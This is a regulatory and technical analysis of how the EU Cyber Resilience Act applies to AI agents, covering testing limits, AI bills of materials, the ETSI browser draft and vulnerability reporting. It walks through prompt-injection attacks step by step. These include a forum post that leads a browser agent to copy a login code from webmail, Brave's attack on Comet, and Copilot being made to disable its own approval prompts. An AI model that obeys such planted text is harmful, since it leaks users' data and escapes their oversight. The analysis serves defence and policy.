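Responsibility under the CRA depends on who puts the agents together. A company that assembles components and sells the result under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, so it must assess the combination. If a customer connects two agents, or if one agent selects another while working on a task, no one has sold the combination. Each vendor must consider foreseeable interactions with other systems, but neither can examine an unknown agent in advance.

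Under the AI Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that this rule doesn't suit an agent that moves into a high-risk activity on its own, when no one deployed it for that purpose.

### Why testers can't try every sequence

A vendor might try to deal with all these changes by testing everything the agent could do. If an agent has k tools and makes n calls, the number of possible sequences of tools is up to:

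kⁿ

An agent that makes five calls, each to any of 20 tools, can produce 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences. Testing them all at one minute each would take about six years. Ten calls give roughly 10 trillion sequences. If a developer adds one tool after the assessment, the five-call total rises to about 4.1 million, and the vendor has tested none of the extra 884,101 sequences.

Not every sequence makes sense, so the formula overcounts in that respect. But it undercounts badly in another, because it distinguishes steps only by the tool's name, so emailing a colleague and emailing a thief count as the same step. The model's output also varies between runs, so a tester needs about 3,000 runs of the same sequence to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

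Conventional programs also have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers use the code to group inputs that the program handles the same way, then test a few from each group. If the code treats every password shorter than eight characters alike, testing a few short passwords is enough. Testers have no such basis for grouping the texts that a language model might read, because two issue reports that look equivalent to a person can lead to different tool calls.

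Partial testing is still worthwhile. Some of the most harmful sequences are short, such as reading a secret and then opening a web address that contains it. With 20 tools there are only 400 possible pairs, and a laboratory could try each with many inputs. Checks that run in ordinary code before every tool call are easier to test, because they apply regardless of which calls came before. Neither approach would have exposed postmark-mcp, whose harmful step took place inside the tool.

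### What a bill of materials lists

If assessors can't predict every change, manufacturers at least need to know what their products contain. The software bill of materials that the CRA requires also records supply chain relationships, which matter when a product uses a component only indirectly. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) gives the example of Log4j, logging software that millions of systems used directly or indirectly. In 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on affected systems.

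An ordinary bill of materials for the coding agent would list the libraries inside the extension. Garberding notes that an AI system also depends on its weights, its training data, any later fine-tuning, and its prompts. These can matter more than the libraries. If someone discovers that an attacker tampered with a public training dataset, a list of libraries won't show which products contain a model trained on it. The list also omits remote tools, because they run elsewhere and aren't part of the product's software.

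It is unclear how much of this the CRA requires, because it defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code", and a file of weights is a long list of numbers that code uses. One could argue that the weights are part of the software because the product can't work without them, or that they are data. The Commission can specify the format and elements of a bill of materials, so it could settle at least some of this question without a new law.

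Two existing formats go further. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, added a machine learning version in June 2023. It can record a model's architecture, its training and inference configuration, references to datasets, performance measurements, and safety considerations. It can also list external services, so it could record a remote tool. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in April 2024, has fields for the type of model, training methods, data handling, and known limitations.

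A field is useful only if someone fills it in correctly. Garberding used OWASP's automatic generator to produce an AI bill of materials for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The result listed "for" and "an" as training datasets and "of Liability" as the model's technical limitations. The generator apparently picked up stray words from the model's documentation. This is one example from one tool, and a developer who knows the model could do much better, but a vendor that rents its model from another company often can't, because it may know little more than the model's name.

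Even an accurate record describes what is in a product but not how it behaves. A vendor can't tell from the model's exact version whether the next issue report will redirect the model. The record would be most useful after a discovery like Koi Security's, when every company needs to know whether it is running version 1.0.16, but only if the record includes the tools that users have added.

### Certificates and attackers who use AI

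A product's security can also get worse without any change to the product, because attackers improve. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI has strengthened this effect enough to make one-time certificates meaningless. The paper is about AI as an attacker and explicitly sets aside the security of AI products, so its argument applies as much to an ordinary router as to the coding agent.

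The argument starts from the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable test if finding vulnerabilities takes skilled people a long time, because the flaws known on the day of sale are then a fair guide to those attackers can use in the following months. But an AI agent might find a flaw a week after the assessment that nobody knew about at the time, for around $100 per attempt. The certificate is still accurate about what people knew on the day, but a buyer can no longer learn much from it about how secure the product is.

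Mayoral-Vilches thinks AI undermines part of the CRA, mainly by speeding up exploitation. Manufacturers can manage a larger number of discovered flaws because the law lets them prioritize by risk. But the duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay protects users only if manufacturers can usually release a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. In a collection of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025.

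These figures support the claim that certificates go out of date quickly. They are weaker evidence that AI is the cause, since most of the fall came before AI agents could exploit vulnerabilities with much success. The paper notes that the time was already shrinking. It also reports that a GPT-4 agent in 2024 exploited 87% of 15 recently disclosed vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 7% figure is no longer very reassuring.

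As a remedy, the paper proposes continuous assessment by defensive AI agents and demonstrates it on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells such security tools, and the demonstration uses the company's own Robot Immune System as the defender. The demonstration can't show that every manufacturer needs such a product, though the commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

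A defender of the CRA would reply that it also imposes duties after sale. The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. It must also test the product regularly during that period. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance has a new section on this testing duty, under which manufacturers should regularly review whether they need to change their tests in response to newly identified threats. A coding agent's vendor could hardly meet that duty by running the same prompt injection tests for five years.

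This reply answers the charge that the CRA ignores what happens after sale, but not the complaint about speed. Even a diligent manufacturer may take longer to release a fix than an attacker takes to exploit the flaw. During the support period, the manufacturer must follow the vulnerability handling rules in Part II of Annex I, but it doesn't have to demonstrate the security properties in Part I again unless there is a substantial modification. If the supplier replaces the coding agent's model with one that is easier to redirect, the vendor's regular tests may well reveal it. The vendor's duties then depend partly on whether a model's susceptibility to an attacker's text counts as a vulnerability.

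## What happens when a current standard meets an AI product? The case of web browsers

Browsers are a hard test of the claim that product security standards leave a coverage gap. Browser engineers have always assumed that a web page may be hostile, so if any conventional standard deals with content that manipulates the product reading it, a browser standard should. The browser standard written for the CRA is EN 304 617, and its latest version is ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); CRA; Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), a draft from August. The draft excludes AI browsers, which several companies now sell and in which an agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms on sites where the user is logged in.

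### What the draft covers

The draft has 74 requirements, grouped under the CRA's general duty of appropriate security and the thirteen properties that follow it. A separate part explains how to test them.

The scope clause begins with the legal definition of a browser, which comes from a Commission regulation of November 2025. That definition includes "browsers with AI agent integration". A few lines later, ETSI excludes these browsers from the standard without giving a reason.

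The draft doesn't define the phrase either. A browser whose assistant can book a flight clearly has an integrated agent. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a browser that only summarises pages, or to one that comes with its agent switched off. Google has added agent functions to Chrome, and Microsoft has added them to Edge, so on a broad reading of the exclusion, the standard might not apply to some of the most widely used browsers.

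AI hardly appears in the rest of the document. The requirements mention language models once, as a tool the manufacturer can use to look for flaws in the browser's source code. An annex lists 13 threats, including a site that accesses another site's data, a malicious script that runs with a trusted site's authority, and a page that imitates the browser's own controls. The list doesn't include text that redirects a model. ETSI notes that the list isn't exhaustive, and the drafters had little reason to add this threat once they had excluded the products it affects.

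### How the exclusion came about

The working group didn't start out with this exclusion. In *The Cyber Resilience Act and web browsers*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM in early 2026, one of the standard's drafters said the group had been asked to cover browsers "including with AI elements". On 25 March, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's technical standards, held a meeting about the draft. According to W3C's *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026), a participant asked whether the scope included "agentic things", and someone replied by quoting the legal definition, which includes AI agents.

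Less than two weeks later, Nannini and colleagues reported that the working group had agreed to leave these browsers out. They explained that standards should reflect the best practice of industry and academia, but AI browsers were so new that there was too little experience to draw on, and the state of the art was changing too fast to standardise.

The August draft still excludes AI browsers but no longer explains why. Onofri, Corti and Lumini, who reviewed an earlier version for W3C, had asked the drafters to state more clearly what was out of scope and why.

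ETSI held a combined public enquiry and vote on the draft from 10 August to 10 November 2026, so voting closed eleven days after the Commission's deadline for the finished standard. The published text could still differ from the draft. The exclusion also may not be permanent, since the speaker at FOSDEM said it was normal for a committee to publish a first version and then improve it.

### What the exclusion means for manufacturers

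Browsers, including AI browsers, are class I important products under the CRA. Once the Commission has cited the browser standard, makers of ordinary browsers can apply it in full and assess their own products. The standard excludes AI browsers, so their makers can't rely on it, even for conventional functions such as encryption, and will normally need a notified body to assess them.

The exclusion therefore leads to more outside scrutiny of AI browsers. If the working group had included them without adding requirements, their makers could have passed the existing tests and avoided external examination. That is a good argument for the exclusion, and a stronger one than the shortage of experience.

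The notified body will have little to examine the agent against, because most of the detailed horizontal standards are due only six weeks before the law applies in full. Nannini and colleagues expect the presumption of conformity to take another 6 to 12 months after a standard is published. Until then, two notified bodies could reasonably ask for very different evidence that a browser resists prompt injection.

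A company might also avoid the examination by selling the agent separately, as an extension to an ordinary browser that the standard covers. The draft defines an extension as an application that runs within the browser but is distinct from it. The company could then do its own assessment of the browser, and probably of the extension too, since an extension isn't a browser and the CRA's lists have no obvious category for it. The user would end up with much the same combination, but authorities might reject this arrangement if the company marketed the two as one product.

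The draft does have a clause for unforeseen functions. If a browser adds "novel features" to one of the standard uses, the manufacturer must assess and mitigate the risks they bring. This clause can't bring excluded browsers back into scope, but it could apply to a more limited AI function, such as page summaries. The browser passes this undemanding test if the manufacturer has assessed the new features and specified a mitigation for every risk it identified. The assessor must confirm that the mitigations are specified, but the listed steps don't include attacking them.

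The risk assessment method in the annex has another weakness. The manufacturer scores eight factors for likelihood and eight for impact, each on a scale up to 9, then multiplies the two averages:

risk = average likelihood × average impact

In ETSI's worked example, a failure of the separation between websites scores about 7.9 for likelihood and 6.8 for impact, for a risk of roughly 53 out of a maximum of 81. Anything above 50 counts as high. One of the likelihood factors is the attackers' skill, which is scored 9 because this attack requires advanced security research.

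Suppose a manufacturer copies these scores for prompt injection but gives skill a 3, because the attacker only has to write a persuasive paragraph. The average likelihood falls to 7.1 and the risk to about 48, which counts as medium. The attack now looks less serious because less skilled people can carry it out. A careful manufacturer could compensate by raising the score for ease of exploitation, but the method leaves that to the manufacturer's judgement.

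The draft's detailed requirements still matter for AI products. A notified body examining an AI browser will probably start from them, and agents sold as extensions will run inside browsers that the standard covers. The requirements on separating websites, on permissions, and on monitoring seem the most likely to stop a manipulated agent.

### The same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port in a web address. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read data that belongs to another. Without this rule, a script on a malicious page could request the user's inbox from a webmail site and read the response, because the browser would attach the user's login cookies to the request. Browsers that enforce the policy block the script from reading the response unless the webmail site allows it.

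The test for this is clear and repeatable. The tester sets up two websites, and a script on the second tries to read a response from the first. The browser passes if it blocks the script when the first site withholds access and lets it read the response when that site allows access. Under other requirements, the browser must keep each site's stored data separate and be able to run different sites in separate processes, so that an attacker who takes over one page can't easily reach the others.

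An attack on an AI browser could go around all of this:

1. A user who is logged in to a forum and a webmail site asks the agent to summarise a forum thread.
2. One post in the thread contains an instruction to find the latest login code in the user's email and post it as a reply.
3. If the injection works, the agent opens the webmail site in a new tab. The browser sends the user's cookies, as it would for any visit, and the inbox loads.
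4. The browser adds the text of the inbox to the model's prompt, which already contains the forum post.
5. The agent goes back to the forum, types the code into the reply box and submits it.

The login code moved from the webmail site to the forum through the model's prompt. No script from the forum read anything from the webmail site, and each page could have run in its own process. The same-origin policy restricts scripts. It does not stop a user from copying a code out of an email and pasting it into a forum, and the agent does the same thing in the user's logged-in sessions.

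The browser would get the same result on a test of the same-origin policy with the agent as without it, because the code that enforces the policy hasn't changed. This could mislead an assessor if the AI browser reuses an existing browser's code, as most browsers do. ETSI's guidance lets the makers of such browsers reuse evidence for security properties they haven't changed, and the maker of an AI browser could truthfully say that the same-origin policy is one of them. But the guidance also warns that even a change that looks cosmetic can affect security, so an alert assessor would have grounds to ask about the agent.

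The assessor could also cite the threat list. Its first entry, a failure of the separation between origins with a direct loss of confidentiality, fairly describes what happened to the login code. But the list is in an informative annex. The binding requirement concerns what scripts can read, and the browser meets it.

The webmail site can't do much about this either. It can refuse to share data with the forum's scripts, and the browser will enforce the refusal, but the agent's visit looks like one from the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of deployed agents, notes that websites have no mechanism for negotiating terms with browser agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

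A browser maker could extend the policy to the agent by using a separate prompt for each origin and letting no data pass between them. That would stop the attack on the login code, but it would also stop the agent from booking a flight that fits the user's calendar, which requires carrying dates from one site to another. Tasks like this are a large part of why people use an AI browser.

### Permissions for extensions and websites

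If the agent is an extension, the draft's rules on extensions apply to the browser that runs it. The browser must divide permissions into separate capabilities. An extension must declare the sensitive capabilities it needs in its manifest (a file that describes the extension), and the browser must ask the user before granting them.

A tester checks this with three small extensions. The first declares a capability and the user approves it, the second declares it and the user refuses, and the third tries to use it without declaring it. The browser passes if only the first extension can use the capability.

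An agent that works on any website needs permission to read and change pages on every website. Once the agent declares this and the user approves, the browser has done everything the standard requires. When the forum post redirects the agent, it becomes a confused deputy again, using only permissions the user has granted.

Another requirement seems more relevant because it bars web pages from reading an extension's data or directly running its functions unless the developer has allowed it. The tester checks this with a web page that tries to call the extension through the browser's programming interfaces, but the forum post doesn't call anything. The extension reads the post because the user asked for a summary, and the model then produces the tool call. According to a note, the requirement also doesn't address leaks within an extension's own code.

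The draft also restricts extensions' ability to run remote code. An instruction in a forum post has a similar effect if the model follows it, but a browser that blocks downloaded scripts will let the instruction through because it is an English sentence.

One of the extension requirements would help. Users must be able to withdraw an extension's access to particular sites after installing it, and the tester confirms that the extension loses access. A user who blocked the agent from their webmail and their bank would stop this attack on the login code, however persuasive the forum post was. But they would have to block it before the attack and accept an agent that can't help with email. The requirement also applies only to extensions. An agent built into the browser has no manifest and isn't listed as an extension, so fewer of these controls apply the more deeply a company integrates its agent.

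Websites also need permission to use features such as the camera, location and payment methods. The browser must obtain "express user permission" and protect the permission prompt from manipulation by the page. A tester tries to cover the prompt, simulate clicks on it, and make it appear just as the user is clicking on something else. If an agent can click on the browser's own prompts, text on the page could persuade it to press "Allow" without any of these tricks.

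The stated objective of that test is that web pages can't obscure, modify or approve prompts, which is broad enough to cover this problem. None of the listed steps would reveal it, because they rely on scripts and visual tricks. However, the manufacturer can fix it with ordinary code that keeps the agent's clicks inside the web page and away from the browser's own controls, and a tester can check that the code works.

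### Monitoring

The draft turns the CRA's logging duty into four requirements, all about what the browser shows the user. It must display:

- the origin of the current page and whether the connection is secure;
- the installed extensions and their permissions;
- the data that each site has stored;
- a visible sign that private mode is on.

None of the four requires the browser to keep a record of what it did. For an ordinary browser, this is a sensible reading of the law, since users generally know which buttons they pressed and a detailed log of their browsing would create a privacy risk.

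An agent may press dozens of buttons while the user is doing something else. After the attack on the login code, all four displays would look normal. The connections were secure, the extensions hadn't changed, and both sites already had stored data. The webmail site's logs would show a visit from the user's usual browser. The user could find the reply on the forum but couldn't reliably tell whether the agent, an intruder or a family member had posted it.

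ETSI describes enterprise browsers with a component that logs activity for audits and investigations, but only as background on how companies use browsers. It doesn't base any requirement on this description.

### Flaws in AI browsing products

An attack very similar to the forum attack has worked on a real product. In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a demonstration against Comet. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in their Gmail account, and posted both as a reply to the comment.

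Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity in late July. Perplexity responded with a fix within days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, so Brave published its findings. It then added that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave competes with Perplexity and gains from bad news about Comet, but it described the attack in enough detail for others to check. Repeated incomplete fixes are what one would expect if no single piece of code is at fault.

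*The 2025 AI Agent Index* suggests what evidence a notified body would have had. It found no published safety evaluations of Comet as an agent, no third-party testing, and no documented containment beyond measures against prompt injection. Comet also worked on its own once the user had started a task, whereas ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive operations. The index relies on what companies disclose, so Perplexity may have run tests it didn't publish.

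Other flaws in browsing agents are conventional. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examined the source code of Browser Use, an open-source agent that controls a browser, and found a critical vulnerability (CVE-2025-47241). An attacker could bypass the project's only security mechanism, a list of websites the agent was allowed to visit, by putting an approved site's name in the username part of a web address. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.1.45.

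The Browser Use flaw was in a specific piece of code that misread an address, and correcting that code removed the flaw. The draft standard would have a reasonable chance of catching a mistake like that, because it requires continuous automated testing of code that handles untrusted data.

### The standard for virtual assistants

Nannini and colleagues conclude that no vertical standard addresses AI products specifically. The August draft for browsers supports this conclusion. But the Commission requested a vertical standard for smart home virtual assistants, which take spoken or written requests and can control other devices in the home. Security World Market's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* lists smart home assistants among the products that ETSI's standards cover, with approval procedures ending between mid-September and mid-November 2026, depending on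 the standard.

A modern assistant of this kind often runs on a language model and calls tools, so it is an AI product in the ordinary sense. The conclusion therefore holds only in the narrower form that Nannini and colleagues also give, which is that no vertical standard is devoted to AI agents, AI systems or software based on language models. They add that the ETSI working group is considering AI risks in its vertical standards, so the standard for assistants could go further than the one for browsers.

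A standard for the category may not cover malicious speech or text. An assistant could meet good requirements on passwords, encryption and updates and still unlock the front door because a voice on the television told it to. Recognising the owner's voice would be a conventional defence, and a laboratory could test it with recordings of other people.

The same defence would fail if the instruction were in a calendar invitation from a stranger. The owner asks what is on the calendar today, the assistant correctly recognises the owner's voice, and the text of the invitation goes into the model's prompt. To detect this weakness, the laboratory would have to send the assistant a hostile invitation and see whether the door stays locked.

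## When is a successful manipulation a vulnerability that must be fixed and reported?

Suppose a laboratory sends a smart home assistant a hostile calendar invitation, and the front door unlocks. The maker might call this a vulnerability and fix it, or call it a known limit of language models and do nothing. The classification has legal consequences because the CRA's duties on vulnerabilities affect whether a company may sell a product, what it must fix and, since 11 September 2026, what it must report to the authorities within 24 hours.

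### Three definitions

Article 3 of the CRA, in the text on EUR-Lex, defines three terms, each narrower than the one before:

- A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit.
- An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions".
- An actively exploited vulnerability is one that, according to "reliable evidence", an attacker has already used against someone's system without the owner's permission.

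Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period. They may not place a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must report actively exploited ones.

The broadest definition does not require a mistake in the code, and "susceptibility" fairly describes how a language model responds to injected text. Recital 51 of the CRA also refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". That recital is about high-risk AI systems, but the CRA uses one definition of a vulnerability for all products. A vendor would therefore struggle to argue that prompt injection is never a vulnerability.

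### Does every language model product break the sales rule?

Read literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would seem to mean that, from December 2027, nobody may place a product on the EU market if its language model reads outside text. Every such product would appear to have a known exploitable vulnerability, because no vendor can rule out prompt injection, researchers have published the technique, and vendors measure it in their own tests.

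Lawmakers probably did not intend this. Recital 51 explains how high-risk AI systems can comply with the CRA, which would be odd if the vulnerabilities it mentions automatically barred them from sale. The literal argument probably fails at one of three steps.

One question is whether the vulnerability is exploitable. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that is not the Commission's official position, say that exploitability depends on the product. Relevant factors include how much access the attacker needs, whether the product uses the vulnerable code, and whether other controls block the attack. In one example, an attacker can skip a smartphone's password check only by taking the phone apart and disturbing its circuits with a laser, so the manufacturer may conclude that the vulnerability isn't exploitable in practice.

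The coding agent is very different from the smartphone, because the attacker needs only an account on a public website and the agent reads the attacker's text as part of its normal work. The case against requiring a fix and a report is stronger for a tool that summarises documents offline and can't take any actions, even if it uses the same model.

It also matters whether the manufacturer knows about the vulnerability. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats an exploitable vulnerability as known if a prominent public database lists it. It may also be known if a researcher has told the manufacturer, the manufacturer's own tests have found it, or reliable media have reported it prominently. The manufacturer still has to confirm that a report applies to its own product. General articles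 about prompt injection may therefore not be enough, but a vendor clearly knows about a vulnerability if its testers got a backdoor into a practice project in 3 of 1,000 attempts.

The CRA also requires vendors to test regularly during the support period, so they couldn't stay ignorant for long without breaching that duty. This limits the apparent reward for not testing.

The literal argument is weakest at the remaining step, the risk assessment. The ban applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", and under the draft guidance the manufacturer decides whether it can securely place the product on the market, given the vulnerability's severity, exploitability and potential impact.

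This discretion has limits. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, manufacturers can't cite cost, commercial strategy or their own risk tolerance to justify a remaining risk. If the available measures aren't enough, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. SCHUTZWERK adds that they can't use a vague disclaimer to shift an unresolved design problem to the customer. A warning in the coding agent's manual that prompt injection is possible would probably count as such a disclaimer.

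The ban also applies only when a product is placed on the market, which for downloadable software means the day the vendor first offers that version. Suppose the vendor first offers version 1.0 on 1 January 2028 and a researcher reports a working injection in February. Downloads of version 1.0 in March don't break the rule, although the vendor must now deal with the vulnerability. If the vendor substantially modifies the product, the ban applies again and covers any vulnerabilities the vendor has learned of since the first release.

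### Where does the weakness lie?

Even if an injection counts as a vulnerability, it isn't obvious what the vulnerability belongs to.

One answer is that the vulnerability belongs to language models as a class, since they all lack a boundary between instructions and data. This is technically accurate, but it gives the coding agent's vendor nothing to repair. The European Commission explains in its FAQs that the duty to "address and remediate" vulnerabilities doesn't always require a patch. Remedies can include advice on workarounds or instructions for switching off a feature. On this reading, the vendor would mostly warn users and limit what the agent can do.

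A manufacturer might also have to notify its model supplier. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability in a component to whoever makes that component, but the draft guidance limits this to flaws in the component itself, excluding those that arise from combining it with other code. If a rented model counts as a component and the weakness lies in the model, the supplier could receive a report of every successful injection from every company that uses its model.

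The weakness could instead lie in the design of the particular product. On this reading, a language model that can be redirected is a hazard, like an unreliable network connection, and the vulnerability is the vendor's decision to give the model both strangers' text and write access to the login code without an adequate check. One agent could then have a vulnerability that another agent using the same model lacks. This reading fits the FAQs' emphasis on access and other controls, and it identifies what the vendor should change. However, someone must decide which checks are adequate, and no harmonised standard yet does that for agents.

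Two of the three definitions cover what an attacker could do, so a vulnerability can exist before anyone has shown harm. Vendors may prefer to say otherwise, but requiring harm matches only the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability. A vendor that waited for a victim before fixing the coding agent would be applying the test for reporting to the duty to repair.

The design reading fits the law best. Under it, the coding agent most resembles the smart home hub in the FAQs, which has a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code and control other devices. The hub's manufacturer may have to provide an immediate patch. The FAQs also describe a router with a flaw in code that never runs. Its manufacturer may only have to document the flaw and remove the code in the next regular release. An agent that reads injected text but can't act on it could reasonably be treated like the router.

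### What the July 2026 guidance says about AI

The Commission's final guidance of 27 July 2026 settles none of this, despite running to more than 80 pages with 67 examples. Orrick reports that the guidance notes a potential overlap between the CRA and the AI Act, and that the Commission has indicated later guidance may address it. The section-by-section overview in cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* covers subjects including open-source software, support periods and reporting, but lists nothing on AI models, agents or prompt injection.

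Industry doesn't seem to have pressed the point either. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which commented on the draft, names three concerns that the final text leaves unresolved, none of them about AI. Vendors therefore have to work out for themselves how the general passages on exploitability and residual risk apply to language models, and national authorities could reach different conclusions about similar agents.

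### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

Security teams track flaws by their numbers in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each number identifies a specific flaw, and the product's own vendor often assigns it. MITRE, which maintains the list, also keeps a catalogue of general types of weakness, called Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It added prompt injection to that catalogue in 2024 as CWE-1427, but the entry doesn't list which products are vulnerable.

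AI flaws usually get a CVE number when a specific change would fix them. EchoLeak got one, and so did a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant (CVE-2025-53773). The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make Copilot edit the code editor's settings so that it no longer asked for approval before running commands. Copilot could then run any command the attacker chose on the developer's computer. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025. Ordinary code can stop an agent from changing its own approval settings whatever the model outputs, so Microsoft could fix this flaw even though the model remained open to injection.

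Vendors have also rejected reports. In September 2025, the security company FireTail told Google that Gemini would follow instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google replied that this was social engineering, a trick played on a person, and not a security bug. FireTail objected that the person can't see the text.

Google's bug bounty programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, covers prompt injections that cause harmful actions, such as unlocking a door or sending someone's email to an attacker. It doesn't pay researchers for merely getting a model to produce forbidden text. Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws similarly rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data without that user clicking anything, but treats one that only changes the model's answer as a content issue.

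The backdoor in the coding agent's project is harder to classify. The harm is serious, but the agent added the backdoor by editing a file, which is its job, and there is no single setting to lock. A vendor might treat this as model behaviour and decline to assign a vulnerability number. It would still have duties under the CRA, because a vulnerability can be known without being in a database. But other companies that use the agent would find no entry when they searched for its known flaws.

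### What a severity score leaves out

Vendors usually rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how the attacker reaches the product, what privileges they need, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage the attack does. CVSS has no metric for how often the attack succeeds.

The closest factor in version 3.1 is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The GitHub Copilot flaw scored 7.8 with low complexity. It would have scored 7.0 with high complexity and everything else unchanged.

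Suppose 10,000 agents read the same hostile issue report. An injection that works half the time would compromise about 5,000 projects, while one that works once in 10,000 attempts would compromise about one. The scores for these two attacks would differ by at most 0.8. Version 4.0 adds a factor for attacks that may need several attempts, but that factor also has only two settings.

The scores also don't show partial improvement. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, it stops nine out of ten attacks that would have succeeded, but the score probably stays the same. CVE records have a similar problem. They normally list the versions a flaw affects and the version that fixes it, but a vendor that has only lowered the success rate can't honestly name a fixed version. The vendor could publish the success rate alongside the score, with the number of attempts and the model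 version.

### The reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect their products' security. The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
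- a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available or, for a severe incident, within one month of the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer submits these reports through a single platform to the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and a national incident response team. It must also inform affected users. Breaching the CRA can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, so it applies to a coding agent on sale today.

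The reporting duty does not cover flaws that only researchers have exploited. Recital 68 exempts vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing. SCHUTZWERK reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said in September that a vulnerability isn't actively exploited if someone has published a working attack but nobody has seen it used. Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak under this rule, since it knew of no attack on customers. Brave's demonstration against Comet would not have triggered a report by itself either.

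### An injection against the coding agent

Suppose the stranger's issue report gets the agent to add the backdoor to a real company's login code. Three weeks later, an employee notices the edit and contacts the agent's vendor on a Monday morning.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, not on Monday, and it becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting the vulnerability. If the vendor's team finds the hidden passage at 3 p.m. on Wednesday and sees that it contains instructions for exactly the edit the agent made, the early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Thursday and the fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Saturday.

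The attacker acted without permission, because the company had not allowed them to change its project. The vendor might reply that the developer had authorised the agent to edit the code, but the definition is about the attacker. The vendor could better justify not reporting by arguing that the edit was an accidental model error, though that is hard to maintain once someone has found the passage.

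The deadline for the final report is harder to determine, because the 14 days start when a corrective or mitigating measure is available, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The vendor could block this passage within an hour and treat that as the measure, although a reworded passage might work the next day. It could instead require approval for any change to login code, which would protect users better but take longer to build.

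It is also unclear whether the reworded passage would be a new vulnerability. If the weakness belongs to the model class, one notification might cover every later injection, and the authorities would learn little. If every successful wording counted separately, they could receive thousands of notifications. Reporting each design weakness once, with updates as attacks change, seems the most workable approach, but the CRA doesn't specify this.

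The company that received the backdoor may also have to report. If it sells the software and the backdoor reaches its customers in an update, the case closely resembles the CRA's example of a severe incident, in which an attacker gets malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates. One issue report could thus lead to notifications from two companies.

Other vendors that use the same model would have to investigate but not necessarily report. For a shared component, SCHUTZWERK asks whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. These questions work well for a software library, but the second is difficult to answer for a shared model, because whether the passage works may depend on each vendor's prompt, tools and filters.

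### What evidence the vendor would need

The code repository's log would show that the agent submitted a change with a valid token. It wouldn't show why. To connect the edit to the attack, the vendor would need:

- the full text of the issue report as the agent read it, since the stranger may have edited or deleted it;
- the rest of the prompt, including any saved notes;
- each tool call with its details, and any approval by the user;
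- the exact versions of the model and the extension.

With these records, the vendor could rerun the same prompt with and without the suspicious passage. If the agent adds the backdoor in 12 of 20 runs with the passage and in none without it, the cause is fairly clear. A failed replay is much weaker evidence, because a passage that works only once in a hundred runs has an 82% chance of failing in all 20. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by then.

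Reporting doesn't require that much proof. A saved copy of the passage and a log showing that the agent read it just before making the requested edit would probably give the vendor reasonable certainty. The European Commission stresses prompt action in its draft guidance. The vendor should record when it became reasonably certain, because ENISA's platform doesn't yet have a field for the moment of awareness, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

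Many vendors won't have this evidence. The records may exist only on the developer's computer, and the prompts contain customers' source code and sometimes their passwords. Collecting all of them centrally would give thieves a valuable target and be hard to reconcile with the CRA's rule that products should process only the data they need. A vendor could keep the full records on the developer's computer for a few months and ask for them after an incident, though an attacker who controls the agent might delete them first.

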